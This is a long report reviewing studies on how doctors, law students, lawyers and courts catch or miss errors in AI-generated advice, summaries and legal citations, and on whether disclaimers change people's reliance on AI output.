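In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias, mostly in software that advises clinicians. They estimated that clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the software's wrong one 6% to 11% of the time, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. This estimate counts only reversals, so it excludes clinicians who read the advice first and never formed their own view. Comparing it with the higher rates at which lay people follow chatbots may therefore mislead.

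The patient safety publication PSQH also describes a real mix-up between Dilantin, a seizure drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem in the order system. The nurse then noticed that the name on the drug cabinet's display differed from the handwritten entry in the medication record, but trusted the display over the handwritten source.

The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested how common this is when checking is easy. Its 120 participants were medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each alert had a link to the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the handbook, which took precedence if the two disagreed.

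When the software raised a false alarm about a safe drug, the students left the drug out in 64% of cases, compared with 7% for the comparable safe drug without the software. The instruction was more useful than most disclaimers because it named the text to check, but it described the alerts as "highly accurate", which may have weakened the instruction. Most of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

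A study by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps doctors catch errors. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

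| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of those may have been hard to grade anyway, and the comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

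Training also made a large difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias at the higher of two training levels were about a tenth of the odds at the lower level. Only about 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) took part, so the true effect could be much smaller.

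### Doctors trained in AI

Training in AI might protect doctors where medical training does not. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

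Half of the physicians received the model's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the participants' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group with the planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

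These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since only half the cases contained one. If the errors affected only those cases, they led physicians to miss a first diagnosis they would otherwise have got right in 29% to 37% of them, depending on whether one uses the raw or the adjusted difference. If all these misses came from the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, the figure for that group is 41% to 52%. This rough estimate suggests that wrong advice led these doctors to miss a correct diagnosis about half the time, even after a course that covered the problem.

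The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice. It did not include a group without AI, so it does not show that a tool with some errors is worse than no tool.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this study, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models.

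The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half as much as the planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the first trial, although the models and participants differed. The traffic light may work less well on a model's own mistakes. Other models are likely to detect an error that a researcher inserts into a sound answer, but several models may share the same outdated dose limit and would then all rate it as correct.

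### Clinical notes and draft replies

Doctors increasingly encounter AI summaries of consultations and patient records. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments with software that writes a clinical note from the transcript of a mock consultation. Fifty doctors compared the 450 notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence.

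The software invented something in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omitted relevant information from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. The doctors classed 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

These rates look low because they are per sentence. In total, the doctors found 84 major inventions and 286 major gaps, or about four major errors for every five notes. Counting every sentence of the transcripts, relevant or not, also lowers the rate of gaps.

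The totals include versions of the software that worked badly. One set of instructions told the model that every decision was "life or death" and had to be 100% accurate. A later set instead listed what the note had to contain, such as drug allergies, exact quantities and symptoms the patient did not have. Across 25 notes, major inventions fell from four to one and major gaps from 24 to ten. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general request for accuracy made summaries of research worse. Together, these results suggest that a model keeps conditions more reliably when the instructions name them. But when Asgari and colleagues tried a different change, having the model extract the facts before writing, major inventions rose to 25 and major gaps to 47.

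Doctors' own notes are a poor standard for judging AI notes. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a human note contains, on average, at least one error and four omissions. Their AI notes averaged about 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions, so they had fewer inventions than human notes have errors, but about as many omissions. The researchers were testing their own software, and other studies have had much worse results. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, reports rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

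Models that recommend treatment come closer to applying a rule. Emergency stroke treatment depends on strict conditions, such as how long ago the symptoms began. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested six language models on this task. Working alone, the models had mean rates of 33.6% for invented content and 38.5% for missing content. When several AI agents shared the work, the rates fell to 20.6% and 24.5%. Missing criteria and contraindications were also the main problem in the NHS library service's check of Google's overviews.

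The doctors who checked these outputs were looking for errors, whereas Biro and colleagues tested doctors who were trying to get through their messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area answered 18 simulated patient messages, with an AI draft for each. Four drafts contained a factual error or left out information that the patient could be harmed by not knowing.

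On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. In the survey afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to fix it, so in a substantial share of cases the physician edited the draft but left the mistake in.

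This makes it hard to interpret the evidence from real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The edits could reflect careful checking or changes to tone and length, since the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. To know whether a doctor checked the content, researchers would need to record whether the doctor opened the patient's file before sending the reply.

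Checking the drafts also uses up some of the time they save. The review found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt their workload had fallen. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, and warns that mistakes in the drafts can cost doctors time.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, is more reassuring. Doctors in the trial received a chatbot's assessment of some patients. An automatic classifier did barely better than chance at telling their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors therefore do not seem to have copied the chatbot wholesale. But the notes would look the same whether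 doctors checked the assessments carefully or ignored them, and the researchers did not plant any errors to catch.

### Trials in which AI help improved decisions

Doctors can also do worse by trusting AI too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which one group of physicians could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and the other could use conventional resources only. Among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources only, so the physicians with access to it missed most of the possible gain.

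Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions much more accurately with AI. They showed 153 physicians photographs of skin conditions and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. The correct answer was among their diagnoses in 16% of cases without AI and about 60% with it.

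Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whereas lay people's accuracy on a simpler task fell by up to 21 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* covers the version of the study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In it, Xu explains that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, while other people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

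Each physician, however, saw about two or three wrong predictions among 12 cases. If physicians were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, they would have got about 0.3 of them right without AI, so even complete deference could hardly have lowered their scores. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred more, is better evidence that experience helps, though the difference was modest.

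In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were difficult to diagnose. In some consultations, the doctors saw suggestions from an assistant that retrieves passages from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. In the control consultations, the assistant ran in the background and the doctors did not see its suggestions.

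Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% of doctors who made the same mistake without seeing it. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the 55.8%.

Even those 17 points are uncertain, because the trial included so few doctors that its result is compatible with both no effect and a fivefold rise in the odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Doctors in the comparison group weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant's benefit look larger. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The trial measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the assistant reported the guidelines correctly.

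### What separates the results

Whether a tool helps depends largely on how accurate it is compared with the doctor. Physicians who recognise one skin condition in nine gain from almost any competent tool. But with suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study would be right in about 62% of cases and the most experienced in about 71%. The tool would therefore help only those who would score below these figures without it.

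People also overrule an accurate tool when it is right. epocrates summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. This fits the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians scored about the same with or without a tool that diagnosed better than they did. Having a professional check summaries of rules therefore does not automatically improve them, because the professional has to be able to tell which ones are wrong.

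Time pressure could plausibly explain why doctors miss errors, but there is little direct evidence for this. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than most doctors can spend on a patient's message, and many still followed the errors. In the prescribing experiment, interruptions and longer lists of drugs did not significantly change how often students followed the software. None of these trials varied the time available, so they can't show how many more errors doctors would miss in a busy clinic.

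Ease of checking has a clearer effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an output is harder to confirm independently. This is a reason to expect doctors to miss fewer errors about protocols and drug labels, which can be checked against a single page, than about diagnoses. But the medical students could open such a page with one click and still followed most false alarms. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also cites earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed.

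Feeling responsible for a decision doesn't guarantee that a doctor will check the AI's answer either. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with German doctors training as GPs, most of whom said that the decision remained theirs. One said they would never simply adopt an AI answer. Yet three recalled cases in which an output had nearly swayed them. Some also thought that GPs were more likely to accept a suggestion without enough checking when they had no colleague nearby to consult. Participants in a simulation may check less than they would at work because they know that no patient will suffer, but the nurse in the Dilantin case was treating a real patient.

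Finally, it matters whether the doctor has already reached a judgement. Xu and colleagues randomly varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction before or after making their own diagnosis. Among physicians who also saw a language model's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its prediction first. Overall, the order made no difference to final accuracy, perhaps because the AI was usually right.

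Doctors always see the AI's version first when they are given a draft reply to a patient or a summary of a protocol. Those who know the protocol can compare the summary with what they remember, but those who open it because the protocol is unfamiliar have no earlier judgement to check it against and are in much the same position as members of the public.

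## Whether lawyers and courts catch the errors

A lawyer is better placed to catch errors in an AI summary of an unfamiliar statute than a doctor is with an unfamiliar protocol. Lawyers read rules for a living, law firms pay for databases of source texts, and opponents in court gain from finding mistakes. Yet courts have dealt with more than 2,300 cases in which someone, sometimes a lawyer, relied on false AI output about the law.

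### Trials with law students

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, four law professors at the University of Minnesota, ran the trial whose task comes closest to summarising a rule. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, about 100 second- and third-year students wrote a memo on restrictions that stay with an object when it changes hands. They had 75 minutes and five sources, and had to set out the elements of the rule and any exceptions. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.

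Students who used AI wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better than those of students who worked without it, and they finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Neither group could use AI for the next two tasks. The AI group did no worse on six questions about the rule, which students answered without the sources, and did better on a memo applying the rule to a client's facts. The professors had expected AI to weaken students' understanding. However, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group's better first memos may explain part of its gain.

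Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos improved, but strong ones often got worse. Grading is imprecise, so some memos with a very high first score would have scored lower the second time even without revision. If the decline is real, good students accepted changes that were worse than their own text.

An earlier trial counted the errors in students' submitted work. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six assignments (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026). The students worked without AI, with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, or with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of four of the six assignments and saved time on five, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Evidence on whether they made the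 work more accurate was mixed.

The students' work contained 11 hallucinations (false material that a model makes up) with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI, which was about the same rate as without AI. These counts include only the errors the students missed. To calculate the share they caught, the researchers would also need to know how many errors the tools made.

The first trial of this kind found smaller gains. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and unevenly.

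In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students find passages in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and judge its quality. Some students got a one-sentence AI summary, some got AI highlighting of passages, some got both and some got neither. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. The summary changed neither time nor quality. Students with both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

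The summary probably did little because the students still had to search the complaint, whereas the highlighting showed them where to look. The students were also working with a complaint, which is one side's account of a dispute and binds nobody. The researchers did not test what happens when the software fails to highlight an important passage, which a reader skimming between highlights could easily miss.

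Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, the average check took 83 seconds instead of 148. The highlighting also increased the trust the employees expressed in the summaries, which would be a drawback if the summaries were wrong.

None of these trials tested whether students would notice a planted error. Law has no equivalent of the trials that gave doctors wrong diagnoses or faulty draft replies.

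### How often legal research tools are wrong

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. Legal publishers also sell tools that retrieve statutes and judgments from their own databases, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested this claim in May 2024 and found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Hallucinations included made-up material and answers that misdescribed a real case or cited one that did not apply.

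LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 42%, according to the 2024 version of the paper. Some of the other answers were incomplete, which does less harm because the lawyer can see that something is missing. Among the complete answers, about one in five from Lexis+ AI and more than two in five from Westlaw were wrong.

A newer test of different products gave better results. In July 2025, Vals AI tested ChatGPT with web search and three legal research tools. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that the legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate, ChatGPT 80% and a comparison group of lawyers 69%.

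On these figures, *e* is at most 22% and *u* is 31%, so the tools would reduce mistakes even if lawyers followed every wrong answer. This assumes they also follow the right answers, which people often fail to do.

The tools' accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on questions that compared the law of many US states. That drop could put them below the lawyers' average, although the lawyers may have found those questions harder too. Publishers are selling tools for this task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that LexisNexis advertises surveys of all 50 states that take minutes instead of weeks.

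### Confident errors about an amended law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested how AI tools handle a rule that has changed. Until India amended its law in 2018, judges could choose whether to order specific performance, which means making someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages. They must now generally order it, subject to exceptions in the statute.

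The researchers wrote 60 short scenarios on Indian contract law, ten of them about specific relief and the amendment. In early 2026 they gave the scenarios to three consumer tools and asked for a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The last column of the table counts the wrong answers with a confidence score of 9 or 10.

| Tool | Correct, all 60 scenarios | Correct, ten on the amended law | Wrong with high confidence |
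|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 6 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI (in WhatsApp) | 41 | 5 | 19 of 19 |

Meta AI reported high confidence in all its wrong answers, so readers could not use its confidence score to find them. In one scenario, a buyer hires someone else to complete a contract and then claims the cost from the seller. The amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice to the seller first, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period.

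John and colleagues suggest that the many old judgments outweigh the new statute in the models. Their results only weakly support this, because each tool got one more scenario right in the group on damages, where the law had not changed in the same way. The confidence scores may be too high, because the researchers told the tools to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict.

They also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Of these, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases to a court could be contempt, but 52.6% checked AI output only "sometimes". At least a third therefore knew the risk and still checked only sometimes. Most (71.1%) had received no formal training on the ethical use of AI.

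Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. These encounters may teach students to check, but students who check more will also find more invented cases. The students were volunteers describing their own habits, and other research on AI suggests that such self-reports can be unreliable.

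### An invented precedent in the High Court

In a British case from 2026, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a judgment that did not exist, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The case began with the kind of search that members of the public make every day. English courts follow earlier judgments as precedents, so an invented judgment can amount to an invented rule.

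The Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Like the charity founder with the £13 fee, the prosecutor had a plausible answer that needed checking.

Many English judgments are free to read online, and a search for this one would have found no text. Checking it would therefore have been about as easy as checking a registration fee, and the prosecutor had the training to understand what an empty result meant.

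The citation still went before the High Court. Nobody on the prosecution side can have read the judgment, because it did not exist. This makes invented cases unusually clear evidence of deference. When a lawyer cites a real case, a reader can't tell from the document whether the lawyer read it or copied a summary.

The last failure came after the error was known. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation of how it had happened "unsatisfactory".

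In other cases the opponent has also missed the error. According to an ABA Journal article reposted by Currier (2026), US judges have admonished lawyers for failing to spot invented cases in the other side's documents, and in at least two cases refused them legal fees or other relief. In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers from a case after learning that both sides were using AI to argue it, as Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*.

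Lawyers who remove an invented case may still leave the invented rule in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases from their document but kept the statements of law the cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. The penalties and costs came to $110,204.38, the largest amount involving a US lawyer in the data that Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed in October 2026.

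### What the case counts can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

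Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

Britain has a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents fall in a group made up mainly of people representing themselves, and 18% in a group for lawyers and their firms. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares do not show which group has the higher error rate, since nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI.

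The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now holds 944 from before 2026 (the current total minus the 1,390 cases of 2026), so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. If the third-quarter figure grew by a quarter and the first-quarter figure stayed the same, the fall between them would disappear.

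*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented more citations than the best version from mid-2024, though OpenAI has released several models since.

But more lawyers are using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of students on summer placements in law firms used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing, a constant number of cases would mean a lower rate of error.

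Nobody can calculate that rate from the database. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides about 40 million US court cases since January 2023 by the 955 or so US entries at the time to get one known hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the entries include only errors that were caught, while the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI. Both make the result lower than the rate for documents written with AI.

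A misdescribed rule is harder to catch than an invented case, because the reader has to open a real judgment and understand it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if the source supports the statement for the right jurisdiction, date and type of court. An AI summary can fail this test even if every case it cites exists.

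The database entries suggest that courts seldom catch misrepresented cases or legal rules when a filing has no other errors. In a copy from 30 May 2026, 42 of the 50 newest entries include invented material. Of the 50, 28 are labeled as misrepresenting cases or legal rules, but only one has that label alone. Judges may start to check the other citations once they have found one that does not exist. They may also suspect AI only when a case is invented, since lawyers were misdescribing real cases long before chatbots.

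The database therefore probably undercounts errors from legal research tools, which draw on real judgments and are less likely to invent cases. Courts do sometimes find these errors. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed documents whose writer admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool, and that 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers.

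Researchers could estimate the missing rate by taking a random sample of court documents and looking up every citation. Free Law Project, the US nonprofit that published Hicks's article, builds free tools for checking AI's work against court records. Software can find the invented cases, but lawyers would have to read the real cases to find misdescribed rules. Researchers would also need a sample from before 2022 to see how often lawyers misdescribed cases without AI.

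### When judges rely on false material

A false statement of law does more harm in a judge's order than in a lawyer's argument, because the order binds the parties unless a court sets it aside. In the Californian case *H. C. v. Contreras*, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI, and records one invented case and one misrepresented legal rule. An appeal court reversed the judgment in May 2026 and sent the case back, so the courts caught the error, but only after a judge had decided the case.

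Such entries are rare. Only about 20 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count concern neither a lawyer nor a self-represented person, and those 20 include expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. Judges may check more carefully than lawyers, but their errors are also less likely to appear in the database, because Charlotin collects decisions that judges themselves write. A judge's own mistake is usually recorded only if a party notices it and a court writes about it.

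False material can also reach an order without the judge using AI, because lawyers in US courts often draft a proposed order for the judge to sign. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* mentions proposed orders among the recent incidents. A judge who signs one without checking the citations may be relying on a chatbot's summary.

Official AI guidance for English judges defines hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results" that models generate, Lee reports in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*. This definition would cover a misdescribed rule as well as an invented case.

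### Duties to check, and whether they work

Lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their citations before AI. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the lawyer who signs a document responsible for it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 adds that law firm managers must set clear policies on generative AI, and that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

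*Farris* (2026), a case in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, involved a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the court said that lawyers must verify both the citations and the "propositions" they submit, whatever tools they use. Checking that a case exists verifies only the citation, so the lawyer also has to read the case to verify the proposition.

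Some states are writing the duty to check citations into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new rule that court documents must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and its State Bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

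The penalties vary. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Where there was a monetary penalty, the median was $3,000. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful, although the dissenting judge described "an astonishing number" of wrong and even invented citations.

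Judges are also more lenient with lawyers who admit their errors. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and made their firm certify its documents for two years. Leniency for admitting errors gives lawyers a reason to correct them quickly, but it may do little to make them check beforehand.

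No study has compared courts with and without a verification rule. Researchers could do so because courts have adopted rules at different times, but they would need the random sample of documents as well as the known cases. A new rule could make judges look harder for errors, which would raise the number of known cases even if lawyers were making fewer mistakes.

Even a personal warning can fail to stop a lawyer from citing invented cases. After learning of an invented precedent in one of his court documents, a lawyer in Alabama promised not to repeat the mistake. According to a judge's opinion quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned him in April 2026.

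## Whether disclaimers help

The evidence so far suggests that disclaimers help a little at best. In one experiment, a disclaimer cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 44%. In another, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its advice. The Alabama lawyer cited an invented case again even though he knew he had already done so. A disclaimer under an AI summary is a weaker warning than his earlier mistake, because it refers to no particular error and appears under right and wrong answers alike.

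Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A disclaimer may get people's attention, lower the trust they report, or change what they do when the output is wrong. Only the last of these prevents mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors. All 18 examined whether people relied on the output, but only six examined whether they checked it and two whether they became sceptical. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, though they are among the easiest safeguards for an organisation to adopt.

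### How often answers carry a disclaimer

Some answers carry no disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. The share of answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

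The yearly averages depend heavily on the choice of models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Still, none of the four 2025 models included one in more than 2.1% of answers, so the fall is too large for the choice of models to explain.

The researchers also report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell for medical images such as X-rays, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the average across the four 2025 models works out at about 10%.

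Sharma and colleagues used a strict definition of a disclaimer, which excluded advice to see a doctor. They also accessed the models through developer interfaces (APIs), where the notices in a chatbot's own app don't appear. ChatGPT and Gemini show a standing line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes. A reader may therefore see a general notice on the page even when the answer itself contains no warning.

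Disclaimers were also scarce on the medical questions most like questions about rules, those about drug safety and interactions, where the answer often depends on a limit printed on a label. Across all years, 2.5% of these answers included a disclaimer, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and their treatment. The count ended in April 2025, and several generations of models have been released since.

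### Whether people notice the notice

Researchers seldom check whether people noticed a disclaimer. The best evidence on official services comes from the services' own design teams. Participants in user research by the Department for Business and Trade skipped warning banners, and most test users of GOV.UK Chat understood its warning only after designers moved it into the conversation.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor way to find out, as a small survey shows. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate about ten short texts each on finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, and others had none. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The averages were 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences between conditions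 were not statistically significant. Texts with no disclaimer averaged 3.12, so people reported almost as much influence when there was no disclaimer.

The sample was small and highly educated, and nobody had to act on the texts, so the survey can't show whether position matters. It does suggest that when people say in a survey that a disclaimer influenced them, their answers are very weak evidence that it did.

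### Whether people say they trust the output less

In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that began as a government unit, asked about 5,000 people to answer questions using government web pages. One task concerned health, and the other involved a binding rule. In the second, a landlord wanted to raise the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy, and participants had to work out whether the tenant had to agree and when the rent could legally rise.

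BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) compared people who had only the pages with four groups, of 914 to 1,026 people each, who also had a chatbot. One of the chatbots came with a statement of AI's risks. Of the people with this chatbot, 59% agreed that AI is trustworthy, the same share as with a similar full-page chatbot without the statement. Of the people with no chatbot, 46% agreed. BIT concluded that using a chatbot changes attitudes more than learning about its risks does.

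This result often has less bearing on wrong summaries than it seems to. The question was about AI in general rather than the answer on the screen. About half of the people given a full-page chatbot never wrote to it, so for them the statement of risks was about something they didn't use. BIT also did not report planting any errors, so the trial can't show whether the warning would have protected a tenant from a wrong answer.

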